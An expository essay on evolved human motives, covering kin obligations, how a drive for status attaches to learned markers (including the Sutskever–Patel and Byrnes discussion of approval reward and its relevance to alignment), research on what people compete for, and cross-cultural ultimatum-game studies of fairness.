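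Kin obligations persist partly because relatives need practical support, and states can reduce that need. Natalie Bau (2021) studied customs in Indonesia and Ghana under which either sons or daughters stay with their parents after marriage and support them in old age. When governments introduced pensions, fewer families followed these customs, and parents invested less in educating the child who would traditionally have stayed. Some of the apparent devotion between the generations therefore depended on the parents' need for support.

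None of this requires a change in the evolved drive. Selection favours much less sacrifice for a cousin than for a child or sibling. Clan life can strengthen the tie between cousins. Those who grow up in one household share some of the cues by which people recognize siblings, repeated marriage within a clan makes its members more closely related, and the clan can punish anyone who refuses to help. Small households and marriage to outsiders remove most of these supports.

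Attachment to close family has not declined in the same way. Canada, Denmark and Sweden have weak extended kinship by the standards of these studies, but they are among the countries where researchers found children working for their parents' employers and owners handing firms to their sons.

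## How a drive for status attaches to markers no ancestor knew

The signs of high status vary much more than the signs that someone is a sibling. A child can recognize a sibling by signs that foraging children also saw, such as a mother nursing a newborn. But children have to learn which markers of status count where they live. Men in parts of New Guinea have won respect by growing enormous yams, and scientists win it when other scientists cite their papers. Many children grow up to spend decades pursuing one of the markers they learned.

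### A desire without a sensor

In November 2025, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel asked the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever whether the lasting power of ancient emotions might be an example of successful alignment. Patel imagined that the brainstem, an old part of the brain, supplies a general instruction such as "mate with somebody who's more successful", and the cortex works out what success means in the society around it.

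Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, replied that it is mysterious how genes could produce such a desire. A liking for food that smells good is easy to explain, because genes only have to connect the cells that detect certain chemicals to the neurons involved in reward. But no sense organ detects good standing, so the brain has to infer it from many pieces of information. It is hard to see how genes could attach a reward to the result of such a complicated computation. Sutskever added that these desires seem to have evolved fairly recently, and that even people with severe mental and emotional problems tend to have them.

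He guessed that genes might attach a reward to activity at a fixed location in the cortex, but he thought this was probably wrong. Cortical neurons connect mostly to their neighbours, so those that work on the same task cluster into regions, which are in roughly the same place in most people. However, when children lose half their brain to surgery, the usual regions can develop in the half that remains. Patel had a similar doubt about people born blind, whose other senses take over the visual areas. He would be surprised if they did not care whether people liked them.

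These cases are evidence against a fixed location in the cortex. They don't rule out fixed circuits deeper in the brain, because surgeons who remove or disconnect one side of the cortex leave the brainstem and hypothalamus in place. But such circuits would still need a way to respond to what the cortex has learned.

### Prestige and dominance

People can gain rank through dominance or prestige, a distinction the anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White drew in *The evolution of prestige* (2001). Dominance is rank that someone takes by threat or force, and prestige is rank that others freely grant for skill or usefulness. Steven Byrnes's essay *Social status part 2/2* quotes everyday examples of both. A worker who hates the boss but obeys for fear of losing the job yields to dominance. A rock star has prestige, because fans want an autograph even though the star can't hurt them.

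Many animals have dominance hierarchies. Zeng, Cheng and Henrich explain them in *Dominance in Humans* with a model in which two animals meet over some food, and each can either fight or give way. If the food is worth 2 units, the loser of a fight loses 4, and each animal wins half its fights, two animals that always fight average (2 − 4)/2 = −1 each. If the first to arrive always fights and the second always gives way, they never fight each other, and each averages 1 over many meetings. If one animal instead always fought, it would get 2 when it arrived first and average −1 when it arrived second, or 0.5 overall.

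Selection can therefore maintain the rule even though arriving first has nothing to do with strength. Age, time in the group or inherited position could settle disputes in the same way, so even dominance can depend on an arbitrary marker.

Some researchers think coercion now has little effect on human status. Foragers often ridicule, exile or even kill people who try to dominate them, and poisoned arrows let a weak person kill a strong one. Zeng and colleagues accept that such resistance limits dominance but argue that dominance still affects who has influence and who has children. One person can also have status from both admiration and the power to coerce, as when a company promotes its most admired engineer to a post with the power to fire people.

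Henrich and Gil-White think prestige arose because people learn so much from one another. A forager who copied the best hunters caught more food, so learners competed to spend time near them. In exchange for this access, learners deferred to the hunters and offered them praise, favours or gifts. A newcomer could then see whom others deferred to and start by copying that person.

This shortcut is useful because skill can be hard to judge directly. Jiménez and Mesoudi (2019) point out in *Prestige-biased social learning* that luck has a large effect on who kills big game. The shortcut also works for any skill. A child who watches whoever other people watch will find the best yam grower in one village and the best boatbuilder in another, without innate knowledge of yams or boats.

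### How people find out what counts

*Prestige-biased cultural learning* (Chudek, Heller and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment in which 23 children aged three and four saw a video of two adults playing with a toy in different ways. Two bystanders watched one of the adults for ten seconds and ignored the other. The adults then chose differently, for example between two drinks. The bystanders' attention more than doubled the odds that a child would copy an adult (odds ratio 2.37, 95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.58), but did not detectably affect which adult's name for a new object the children learned.

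A second experiment suggested that children are selective about what they copy from a popular adult. If bystanders had watched her use objects, children copied how she used other objects but not what she liked to eat. If bystanders had watched her show her food preferences, children copied what she liked to eat but not how she used objects.

Adults can learn to use a new marker. Brand, Heap and colleagues (2020), in *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige*, recruited 269 people for an online quiz in which players could copy one another's answers. In the second round, they could choose to see how often each player had been copied in the first. When the earlier copying had been based on scores, players used this number to choose whom to copy. They showed no preference for it when the earlier copying had been based on random ID numbers, or when they could see the scores.

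The players could win $20 for doing well, so they may simply have reasoned that people with high scores had attracted more copying. Researchers have cited two other studies as evidence of an evolved bias towards copying prestigious people, but Chellappoo (2021) argues that ordinary goal-directed choice explains them equally well. Other findings are mixed, and Brand and colleagues mention a larger study in which children were no more likely to copy a prestigious adult's pointless actions than anyone else's.

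Outside the laboratory, prestige does seem to follow useful skills, though sometimes with a delay. Jiménez and Mesoudi describe a study of the Hadza of Tanzania in which hunters with better reputations shot more accurately, could draw heavier bows and knew more animal calls. Among the Tsimane of the Bolivian Amazon, good hunters still get more respect. But schooling and fluent Spanish predict who has influence when the community meets to settle a dispute, and hunting skill no longer does.

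People can therefore work out what their neighbours value, whether through a special bias or general intelligence. This ability doesn't explain why they want their neighbours to value them.

### Approval reward

Saying that people have an innate drive for prestige only names the desire. In *Social status part 2/2*, Byrnes objects that explanations of this kind leave out how genes could build the drive into a brain. He has proposed a mechanism he calls approval reward, a response to other people's feelings towards oneself. It is a hypothesis, and nobody has yet found the brain circuit responsible.

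*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), the latest version of Byrnes's proposal, divides the brain into two systems. One includes the cortex and amygdala and learns from experience. The other is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, where genes specify circuits for innate reactions such as hunger. The difficulty is that the cortex learns its concepts, so genes can't specify in advance which pattern of activity there will represent an insult and which a bus timetable.

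Suppose a girl plays the violin for her teacher, and the teacher looks up and smiles. According to *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, simple innate detectors in the girl's brainstem respond to the face and the eye contact. Her attention jumps to the teacher, and for a fraction of a second she stops attending to the feelings in her own body.

Her brain then uses what it has learned about her own feelings to register the teacher's. Whenever the girl has felt pleased, circuits that learn to predict innate reactions have linked her concept of pleasure to the innate signal for it. The teacher's smile brings that concept to mind, so the circuits produce the signal again. Because the detectors have just registered another person, the signal now represents the teacher's pleasure.

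If the girl feels friendly towards the teacher, the teacher's pleasure is rewarding to her. (If she saw the teacher as an enemy, she would enjoy the teacher's displeasure instead.) The reward is stronger when more seems to be at stake, so a smile from the teacher affects her more than one from a stranger on the bus.

So far, this explains only why she would want the teacher to be happy. To explain why she also wants to be liked, Byrnes points to when the circuit is most active. Eye contact triggers it strongly, and someone who makes eye contact with the girl, turns to face her or calls out to her is usually thinking about her. The pleasure she finds rewarding is therefore mostly other people's pleasure about her, and she comes to want them to feel it.

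Learning then extends the reward to people who aren't present. In the same way, people who fear spiders may shudder on hearing that one is on their back, before they see or feel it. In the interview *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, the neuroscientist Marblestone told Patel that he would feel innate embarrassment at the thought of the AI researcher Yann LeCun listening and objecting that Marblestone had described his theory badly. Human ancestors had no podcasts, but they needed to avoid angering important members of their group. Approval from an online audience could be rewarding for the same reason, even if nobody sees anyone's face.

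Approval reward would explain why markers of status can change so easily, since nothing in the circuit is specific to violins or yams. The girl practises because people she looks up to admire good playing. If she had grown up among yam growers, the same circuit would have rewarded her for growing a large yam. The circuit could also work in someone born blind, because hearing a person speak to them would trigger it. Byrnes thinks dominance depends on a separate drive to feel feared.

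Marblestone thinks Byrnes has essentially answered Sutskever's question, though he calls Byrnes's work "very speculative". Byrnes is confident about the innate detectors and the learned predictions but much less confident about the social circuit, which he calls "oversimplified at best". He suggests looking for part of this circuit by finding the brainstem's face detector and tracing where its signals go.

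Personality surveys would be a weaker test. If one circuit produces both compassion and the wish to be liked, one might expect people with a lot of one to have a lot of the other, but Byrnes's impression is that they often don't. He suggests that some people react weakly to a distant voice but strongly to eye contact, so their circuit is active mostly when someone is thinking about them. He may be right, but this explanation also makes the theory compatible with almost any combination of the two traits.

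### Can selection aim at an abstract concept?

People adopt new markers of status so easily that Eli Tyre questions the usual lesson from human evolution. In *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*, Tyre argues that condom use is a poor guide to what happened to the status drive. People still recognize status, whether it comes from money, technical skill or military success, and they plan careers over decades in professions that did not exist among foragers. Selection may have failed to make people want inclusive fitness, but it seems to have made many of them want status, and this desire survived modern technology.

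After many objections, Tyre called the post "badly written" and defended a narrower claim, that selection can make people want something abstract, because it made them want status. Tyre had sometimes heard that selection could only make people want things close to the senses, such as sweetness, and so could never have made them want something as abstract as fitness. Tyre now says the status example doesn't show that selection succeeded in aligning humans or that aligning AI is easy.

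Tyre contrasts status with male sexual desire. Heterosexual men tend to find certain visible features attractive, and learning that a woman is infertile doesn't make her less attractive to them. Nobody can list similar features for status, which people seek even on internet forums where they know one another only by reputation.

If approval reward exists, it supports the narrower claim but also limits its reach. Byrnes replied to Tyre that the mechanism works because "I am happy" and "you are happy" share the concept of happiness, which the brain can learn from its own feelings. It couldn't work for a concept like inclusive fitness, because the brain has no innate signal for having many descendants. People would also be seeking approval, which usually comes with status but could come without it, for instance if they became attached to flattering AI companions.

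One commenter thought Tyre had combined several ideas. People use their understanding of the world to pursue status and plan for it over many years, but they do the same when they want children. That is a different claim from the theory that selection left people with a collection of separate motives that don't add up to a single, precisely defined goal. Most people may likewise have several loosely related desires, such as to impress their friends, avoid embarrassment and win arguments. The commenter had never seen anyone define status precisely enough to check whether all these desires aim at it.

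Tyre also worried that "status" might have been defined after the fact as whatever people ended up seeking. Another commenter extended this objection, arguing that if human genes had been slightly different, people would have sought slightly different things, and we would now call those things status. In some other primates, being groomed is a sign of rank. The commenter did not start seeking chances to be groomed after learning this, so the human drive doesn't aim at status in general.

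### Defining status before looking at modern life

Studies of infants help to answer this objection because they don't depend on what modern adults pursue. According to Zeng and colleagues, babies aged six to ten months expect bigger or stronger individuals to get their way. Before their first birthday, they also seem to expect that if A dominates B, and B dominates C, then A will dominate C. Other primates make similar inferences. The concept of dominance therefore describes more than adult ambitions, although babies can understand rank without wanting it.

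Henrich and Gil-White defined prestige as freely given deference, based on what selection should favour in a species that learns by copying. Their theory therefore specifies in advance what a drive for prestige would seek. The experiments on children and quiz players tested the theory's predictions about whom people copy, but did not measure whether people want others to defer to them, or why.

A more direct test would separate a marker from the respect it brings. Researchers could follow young Tsimane men while speaking Spanish replaces hunting as a source of influence. If the men want respect, those who care most about their standing should put more effort into Spanish and less into hunting. If they have come to want the marker itself, they should keep trying to be great hunters after people stop admiring great hunters. The researchers would have to account for hunting done for food.

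The definition must also be narrow enough that some modern behaviour fails to meet it. In a small foraging group, admiration came from people who could share food, teach a skill or take one's side in a dispute, so one could define the target as the freely given respect of people who might help. Under that definition, a surgeon whose colleagues admire her has reached the target, a singer with a million distant fans has reached it only in part, and an anonymous video-game champion whose admirers will never learn his name has mostly missed it.

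## What modern people compete for

Psychologists disagree about whether people want status for its own sake. Several well-known lists of basic human motives leave it out, and some researchers think people seek status mainly in order to be liked. *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?* (Anderson, Hildreth and Howland, 2015) sets four criteria for a fundamental motive and reviews studies from psychology, economics and other fields against them. It uses "status" to mean roughly what Henrich and Gil-White call prestige, and excludes dominance.

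### Four criteria for a fundamental motive

One criterion for calling the desire for status a basic motive is that satisfying it should affect well-being in the long run. In friendship groups, workplaces and neighbourhoods, people with more status reported greater well-being, with an average standardized coefficient of 0.45. Business students who gained status when they moved from school to a job became happier, and those who lost status became less happy. But cheerful people may also earn more respect. In experiments, researchers changed people's sense of their own status by asking them to imagine a conversation with someone above or below them, which reveals little about lasting effects.

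The motive should also produce many kinds of behaviour, and this is where the evidence is strongest. People who want to look competent exaggerate their abilities and avoid asking for help. In a survey of 1,500 office workers, seven in ten said they would give up a raise for a better job title, and file clerks liked the title "data storage specialist". A review of 208 stress experiments found that the hormone cortisol rose more than three times as much when other people might judge participants badly as when nobody was judging them.

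The desire for status is a fundamental motive only if it doesn't merely serve another one. Anderson and colleagues concentrate on the need to belong, and report that status still predicted well-being in every study that took social acceptance into account. People also boast and refuse help to gain status, even though this can make others like them less. The review did much less to rule out that people want status for the money or partners it brings.

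Finally, the motive should appear in everyone. A survey of more than 60,000 people in 123 countries found that those who felt respected were happier in every region, although its measure of respect also included feeling proud of something. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that other cross-cultural research is scarce.

Not everyone wants to be at the top. In a laboratory task, 88% of participants wanted the first or second rank, but only 55% wanted to be at or near the top of their own groups, such as a sports team. People tended to choose a lower rank when they thought the group expected it of them, so some may have hidden a wish for higher rank, while others may care less about rank.

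### What earns respect in 14 countries

Buss, Durkee and colleagues (2020), in *Human Status Criteria*, asked 2,751 people in 14 countries how 240 acts, traits and events would affect someone's status and reputation among their peers. The scale ran from −4 to +4. These are some of the items with the largest effects:

| Raises standing | Average | Lowers standing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being a trusted group member | 3.05 | Being known as a thief | −3.30 |
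| Being intelligent | 2.96 | Being unclean or dirty | −2.96 |
| Getting into a prestigious university | 2.95 | Being stupid | −2.71 |
| Being an exceptional leader | 2.80 | Having bad manners | −2.62 |
| Having a well-paid job | 2.64 | Being unreliable | −2.42 |
| Being brave in the face of danger | 2.56 | Getting dismissed from school | −2.28 |

Foragers would have understood most of this list, though they had no universities or salaries. The ratings were similar across countries. New groups of Americans rated the same items, and their answers correlated at 0.73 or more with those from each of the 14 countries. Most criteria affected men's and women's standing about equally, but a higher-earning spouse raised a woman's standing and lowered a man's.

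The study probably understates local differences. American undergraduates suggested most of the items, so the list contains few things that matter in only one place. Participants were about 23 on average, an age when university admission may seem especially important.

Whether a criterion is local also depends on how broadly one describes it. Buss and colleagues note that Canadians may admire hockey players, Europeans footballers, and some Amazonian peoples the winners of chest-pounding duels. All three might count as admiration for athletic ability. But a description as loose as "whatever people value" would make every criterion universal, and the researchers leave open how general the description should be.

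Durkee, Lukaszewski and Buss (2020) tested whether people gain status by being able to help others or by being able to harm them. *Psychological Foundations of Human Status Allocation* reported that, across 14 nations, the ability to help others predicted status, while the ability to harm them predicted it weakly or not at all. Cheng, Tracy and Henrich (2021), in *Dominance is necessary to explain human status hierarchies*, objected that the study's predictors were too closely correlated to separate their effects. Durkee's group reanalysed the data in *Status foundations* and still found that the ability to help mattered more. Questions about status may also make people think of admiration more readily than fear, so the result is better evidence about prestige than about who gets their way.

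### Meat and modesty in the Kalahari

The Ju/'hoansi of Botswana and Namibia lived mainly by hunting and gathering until the later twentieth century. A large animal provides more meat than one family can eat, so hunters share it. In forager societies generally, men who share more meat gain a better reputation and are more attractive to women, according to research summarized in *Meat Acquisition Skill and Male Reproductive Success in Guinea Baboons*.

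A Ju/'hoansi hunter must not boast about what he provides. In *Eating Christmas in the Kalahari*, the anthropologist Lee (1969) described buying a huge ox for a Christmas feast. For days, people told him it was a bag of bones and would leave everyone hungry. The ox turned out to be fat, and Lee learned that the Ju/'hoansi insult every kill this way. According to the website Peaceful Societies, they do this because a man who thinks himself important may become arrogant and perhaps violent.

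A rule against boasting implies that some people want to stand out. Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden (2025), in *Egalitarianism is not Equality*, argue that self-interest, including concern about status, helps to keep foragers relatively equal. People build a reputation by being generous, and they resist anyone who tries to rise too far above others. Some differences remain. Hadza men with better reputations as hunters had younger wives, although *Status does not predict stress among Hadza hunter-gatherer men* found that the men's status did not predict their stress.

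People in industrial societies also penalize open ambition. *Be careful what you wish for* (2024) reports five studies with 1,811 participants, including real groups and online experiments. Participants gave less status to people who seemed to want it, because those people seemed more selfish. An expensive car may be useful partly because its owner can display success without mentioning it.

### Higher rank or higher income

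Solnick and Hemenway (1998), in *Is more always better?*, measured how much people will give up for rank by asking them to choose between two imaginary worlds. In one question, they could earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000, or $100,000 while others earned $200,000, with prices the same in both worlds. According to Harvard Magazine, 48% of the 257 participants, all students and staff at Harvard's School of Public Health, preferred earning less but ranking higher. Participants cared most about relative attractiveness and intelligence, and least about relative vacation time, according to *Mea Culpa*, a summary of such surveys by the economist Robin Hanson.

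Germans were less willing to pay for rank. In *Revisiting Positional Choice*, Behringer, Endres and van Treeck (2024) asked 1,552 people to choose between €3,000 a month while others received €2,000, and €4,000 while others received €6,000. Only 32.8% chose the higher rank, even though it would have cost them a quarter of their income rather than half. The German survey let people say they had no preference, which may explain part of the difference. A child's IQ was the only item for which more people chose a relative advantage than an absolute one. Just over half preferred a shorter working week even if others worked still less.

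People who often compared themselves with others were more likely to choose rank. For income, each additional point on a seven-point scale of social comparison raised the probability of choosing rank by 3.7 percentage points, which suggests that the question measures concern about standing.

People may want to be richer than others or only to look richer. In *Feeling Rich or Looking Rich?* (2025), Bottan, Perez-Truglia and colleagues separated these wishes in a survey of 4,934 Americans by varying a person's income, the country's average income and what others believed the person earned. In the main version, participants won money for correctly predicting what most others would choose, so they didn't have to admit to vanity.

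The answers imply that someone earning $50,000 a year would give up about $130 to have others believe their income was 1% higher, and about $82 for everyone else to earn 1% less. Lowering other people's incomes also makes a person look richer by comparison, which could account for the whole $82. The researchers estimate that privately knowing one is richer matters at most 19.3% as much as looking richer. When they asked people directly about their own preferences, the average participant preferred to look poorer, presumably because few people like to admit wanting to show off.

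Participants' preferences varied widely around the averages. Some would give up income to make other people richer, and a minority preferred to look poorer even in the main version. This minority may have feared envy, crime or requests for money, like the Kenyan women who hid their earnings from relatives.

All these choices are hypothetical. *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* argues that the answers depend on how researchers design the survey, and that people's actual choices show that they care about real income. Many migrants, for example, move to a rich country where they start near the bottom. But they may still compare themselves with people in their home village.

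### Cars, degrees and likes

People's actual purchases of visible goods are evidence of what they compete for. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2018) worked with an Indonesian bank that offered some customers a platinum credit card and others the same benefits on an ordinary-looking card. Of the customers offered the platinum card, 21% accepted, compared with 14% of those offered the plain one. Anderson and colleagues report that Tsimane men who earn more money spend a larger share of it on conspicuous goods such as watches and radios.

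One household's gain can influence what its neighbours buy. Each week, a Dutch lottery picks a postcode and gives cash to everyone there who bought a ticket, and a new BMW to one of them. Peter Kuhn and colleagues (2011) found that people without tickets who lived next door to winners spent more on cars than other people without tickets, though their own incomes had not changed. They may have wanted to keep up with the winners, or a car next door may have given them the idea.

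Competition for credentials works similarly, because a place at a famous university is valuable partly because most applicants don't get one. In the American survey, people cared more about how others saw their grades than their income. Raj Chetty, David Deming and John Friedman (2023) compared applicants who got into elite American colleges from the waiting list with those who didn't. Going to an elite college instead of a leading public university had little effect on average earnings, but it raised the chance of reaching the top 1% of earners by about half and almost tripled the chance of working for a prestigious firm.

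Students can want both knowledge and prestige from school, and parents want both for their children. Hanson argues in *Dreamtime Social Games* that people say they go to school to learn useful things but gain prestige while learning little. He understates how much they learn, since Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018) found that each extra year of education raises intelligence test scores by one to five points.

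Online approval can motivate people even when it comes from strangers. Björn Lindström and colleagues (2021) analysed more than a million social media posts by over 4,000 people. Users posted again sooner when their posts had been getting more likes, much as an animal presses a lever faster when food comes more often. On Wikipedia, Michael Restivo and Arnout van de Rijt (2012) gave an informal award called a barnstar to 100 randomly chosen editors from the most active 1%. The recipients' median output was 60% higher than that of 100 similar editors who received nothing. The award brought no money, and most editors use pseudonyms.

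### Hanson's theory that wealth misleads people about their rank

Hanson thinks modern people are unusually eager for status because they overestimate how much they already have. In *We Moderns Are Status-Mad*, he proposes that people evolved to judge their overall rank in a large community by their absolute wealth. Before industry, average wealth differed little between societies over the long run, so a person with plenty of food and possessions usually ranked high. Economic growth then made nearly everyone in some countries rich by the old standard. On this account, wealth is no longer a reliable sign of high rank, just as sweetness became a less reliable sign of calories when chemists made sucralose.

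People who think they rank high can be expected to behave like members of an elite. Hanson says this explains why they stay in school longer, take up more arts and sports, argue about politics and fight less. High rank protects many animals from stress, so he expects people who believe they rank high to live longer. He also attributes falling birth rates to people putting off children while they pursue still higher status.

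He makes an exception for a person's standing among close associates, because people have better evidence about that. He later added that the habit of judging rank by wealth may have arisen only with farming, when communities grew to about a thousand people, too many for everyone to know each other.

The simpler alternative is that people track their actual standing relative to others. If everyone's income doubled, a nurse with a middling income should feel and act as if she had risen in society according to Hanson's theory, but should feel and act no differently if she tracks her actual standing. If everyone else's income doubled and hers stayed the same, Hanson's theory predicts no change, while the alternative predicts that she would feel she had fallen.

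The evidence mostly favours comparison with others. *A test of the predictive validity of relative versus absolute income* (Brady, Curran and Carpiano, 2023) followed the same Americans over time, using four measures of health, distress and life satisfaction. Relative income, meaning a person's place in the income distribution of their time and country, predicted all four much better than absolute income did. This is a direct problem for Hanson, because it concerns rank in a large society and not only among friends.

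The same pattern appears in smaller groups. In England, people who earned more than others in their region of about 5,000 residents were more satisfied with their lives. Kerwin Charles, Erik Hurst and Nikolai Roussanov (2009) found that Americans with similar incomes spent more on cars, clothes and jewellery when people of their own race in their state were poorer. If absolute wealth were the cue, other people's incomes shouldn't have mattered.

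The long trends Hanson cites have other explanations, even if, as he could reply, wealth changes behaviour without changing how satisfied people feel. Vaccines and clean water prevented many deaths, and one reader of his essay suggested that people fight less when losing their property no longer means starving. The steep recent fall in births among poorer women is also hard to reconcile with a feeling of being rich. Hanson has also had to assume that modern people don't see whatever cue led ancient kings to have many children. His theory might still explain part of some trends, but nobody has shown that people in richer societies overestimate their rank for the reason he gives.

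### Whose respect people gain

The drive for status often passes the target test if people track their real standing, because the respect they gain comes from people who might help them. Much of the evidence that Anderson and colleagues reviewed comes from groups of friends, classmates and co-workers, who can share knowledge, recommend someone for a job or take their side. Being a trusted group member also ranked first among the 240 items in the 14-country study.

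People who seek respect benefit from it less often when their audience consists of strangers. Bottan and colleagues asked about income relative to the whole country, and people were willing to pay for the good opinion of others they would mostly never meet. Looking rich to strangers can still bring better service or a useful introduction. But a driver who buys an expensive car to impress people in traffic will get nothing from most of them, and the same goes for someone who posts for likes from accounts that never reply.

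People can also respect someone who can't help them. Strength still raises men's standing, but Buss and colleagues know of no evidence that it makes business or university teams more successful. Programmers who defer to a colleague because he is tall and muscular may be following a cue that was more useful for choosing a hunting partner.

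## Fairness norms

In the 14-country survey of status, being known as a thief was among the things that lowered a person's standing most. People also object to others taking too much when nobody's reputation is at stake, and some give up money to stop it. Foragers had good reason to object, because they shared food and work with the same few dozen people for years, and anyone who always let a partner take the larger part would have eaten less. The drive is therefore directed at partners who take more than a fair share of what people have produced or received together. People largely learn from their society how big a fair share is, and the answer has varied widely between societies.

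### Dividing ten dollars

Economists study the drive for fairness with the ultimatum game. Two strangers have $10 to divide. One, the proposer, offers part of it to the other, the responder. If the responder accepts, each keeps their part, and if the responder refuses, neither gets anything. They play once and never learn each other's names.

*"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) reports that students most often offer half the money, and that their offers average 40% to 45%. Responders refuse offers of 20% about half the time. When $10 is at stake, that means giving up $2 to deprive a stranger of $8. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer, even a single cent, and a proposer who expected this would offer only the cent.

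Even a selfish proposer can have reason to make a high offer in the ultimatum game. If half of responders refuse $2 out of $10, a proposer who offers it can expect 0.5 × $8 = $4. If everyone accepts $4, offering that much leaves $6, so a selfish proposer earns more by offering $4. The dictator game removes the risk of refusal by giving the second player no say. Students then give 20% to 30% on average, and the most common gift is nothing. Fear of refusal therefore explains much, but not all, of what students offer in the ultimatum game.

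The refusals are harder to explain by self-interest. Raising the stakes to as much as three months' income barely changed the results, and some Americans still refused a small share of $400.

Refusing a low offer makes more sense between people who will meet again. If two people divide $10 every week, a responder who always accepts $2 has $20 after ten weeks. One who refuses the first offer, and so persuades the partner to offer $4 from then on, has $36. Selection could have favoured anger at low offers for this reason. People still feel this anger in a single anonymous game, where it can't raise later offers.

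Research on other animals gives this account less support than people often assume. Keith Jensen, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello (2007) found that chimpanzees in a simplified ultimatum game accepted almost any offer above zero. Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal (2003) found that capuchin monkeys often refused cucumber when a neighbour got a grape. But Oded Ritov and colleagues (2024) pooled similar experiments on 18 species and found no good evidence that animals refuse food because another animal did better. If the human motive evolved, much of it may have evolved after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

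### Fifteen small-scale societies

Nearly all the early players of the ultimatum game were university students. In 1996, Joseph Henrich tried it with the Machiguenga, who farm, hunt and fish in the Peruvian Amazon. Proposers offered 26% of the money on average. Responders refused one offer out of 21, although more than three-quarters of the offers were below 30%. Henrich wrote in 2000 that responders seemed to think it was bad luck to have that role, and did not feel that the proposer had treated them badly. When he used the same instructions with graduate students in Los Angeles, they offered 48% on average.

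A team of anthropologists and economists then ran the game in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. Players divided a sum worth at least a day's local wages. Average offers ranged from 26% to 58%, a much wider spread than among students in different countries. The Machiguenga were near the bottom, and the whale hunters of Lamalera, in Indonesia, were at the top.

Responders varied even more. The Tsimane of Bolivia accepted all 70 offers, though almost half were 30% or less. Hadza foragers in Tanzania refused nine of the 21 offers of 20% or less. The Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea refused offers above half about as often as offers below half, probably because accepting a large gift there puts a person in the giver's debt.

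Proposers did not commonly offer the smallest possible amount in any of the societies. But in about half of them, responders accepted nearly every offer, as a purely self-interested person would.

Henrich and colleagues found that offers tended to be higher in societies where people traded more and depended more on working with people outside their immediate family. Machiguenga families can produce almost everything they need themselves, while a Lamalera whale hunt needs a large group of mostly unrelated people. Age, sex, education and relative wealth did not predict a person's offer. A person's society did, but it accounted for only about 12% of the variation in individual offers.

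The experiments also differed a little from place to place. In Lamalera, for example, players divided packets of cigarettes so that the game would not look like gambling. These differences did not match the differences in offers, and the same researcher got quite different results among neighbouring peoples in Ecuador using the same procedure.

### Markets, religion and community size

A second round of experiments, with ten new populations and five from the first round, measured trade more precisely. In *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (2010), Henrich measured it as the share of calories that a household bought, which ranged from zero among the Hadza to 100% in Accra and a community in Missouri.

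The 2,148 participants played the ultimatum game, the dictator game or a third game in which an onlooker could punish the person dividing the money. In a $10 version of this third game, the onlooker would have $5 and could spend $1 to take $3 from a greedy divider. Punishing a divider who had kept $9 would leave the divider with $6 and the onlooker with $4, and the person who had received only $1 would gain nothing.

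People offered about two to three percentage points more of the stake for every 20-percentage-point increase in the share of food their community bought. Differences in market trade accounted for 52% of the variation in average dictator-game offers between the 15 populations. Christians and Muslims also offered more than followers of local religions in two of the games. Someone who bought all their food and belonged to a world religion would give about 23 percentage points more in the dictator game, and 20 more in the ultimatum game, than someone who grew or hunted all their food and followed a local religion.

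The result for religion is uncertain. Nearly nine in ten participants were Christian or Muslim, and the difference disappeared when the analysis controlled for continent. The result for markets held up, but it is a correlation. Trade may teach people to treat strangers fairly, or people who already do so may find it easier to trade.

People in larger communities were more willing to punish. The statistical model predicts that the most common response is to leave every offer unpunished in a community of 50, and to punish any offer below half in a community of 5,000. Henrich suggests that people in a small community stay honest because others gossip about cheats and stop helping them. In a large community, a cheat can find new partners who haven't heard the gossip, so people have to punish cheats directly.

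### Children who turn down treats

Experiments on children separate the dislike of having less than someone else from the dislike of having more, which adult games can mix together. Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues (2015), in *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies*, tested both in 866 pairs of children aged four to 15. An experimenter divided treats between two children sitting opposite each other, and one child could accept or refuse the division. If that child refused, neither got anything.

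Children in seven countries chose whether to accept or refuse divisions of treats between themselves and another child. In all seven countries, they came to refuse more often when they would get one treat and the other child four than when the division was equal. This difference appeared by ages four to six in the United States and Canada, but only by about ten in a Maya village in Mexico. When the deciding child would get four treats and the other child one, refusals became more common only among older children in the United States, Canada and Uganda.

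Refusing a worse share is much easier than refusing a better one. A child who turns down one treat loses little and stops the other child from getting four, while a child who turns down four treats makes a larger sacrifice and also deprives the other child of one.

Refusing the worse share may have more to do with rivalry than with fairness. Blake and colleagues accept that children may refuse it just to stop a competitor from getting ahead, and suggest that the Maya children were slower to refuse because they lived in a close community with less competition. In the status surveys, adults also gave up income to rank higher. But some children also refused the better share, which a child who only wanted to get ahead should not do.

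The researchers suggest several reasons why this second kind of refusal appeared where it did. Western parents may encourage children earlier to think about their reputation, and children in market societies may see adults follow stricter rules about equal sharing. The Ugandan children may have been influenced by their schools' frequent contact with Western teachers and researchers, or they may have had other reasons. None of the seven samples came from foragers or herders. Children who accept the better share at ten may also refuse it as adults.

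### Luck, merit and cost in 60 countries

In these games equal shares are usually the obvious fair division because nobody has earned the money, but that changes when people have worked for it. In *Fairness Across the World*, Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2025) used the 2018 Gallup World Poll to ask more than 65,000 people in 60 countries to judge a case in which one person might deserve more. Those countries contain about 80% of the world's population.

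Two online workers did the same task, and then one received $6 and the other nothing. Participants, who had no money at stake, each decided the final payments for a real pair of workers. They could leave the division at $6 and $0, change it to $4.50 and $1.50, or split the money equally. Some learned that a lottery had picked the winner, and others that the winner had done the task better. In a third version, a lottery picked the winner, but only half of any money that participants moved would reach the other worker.

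In a 2020 draft, Almås and colleagues measured how unequally people divided money between two workers. They divided the difference between the two payments by the total, so giving one worker everything scores 1, a three-to-one split scores 0.5 and an equal split scores 0. They reported that the average score was 0.26 higher when the money had first gone to the better worker than when it had been assigned by luck. Making it costly to move money raised the score by only 0.05, although economists usually treat such costs as the main argument against redistribution.

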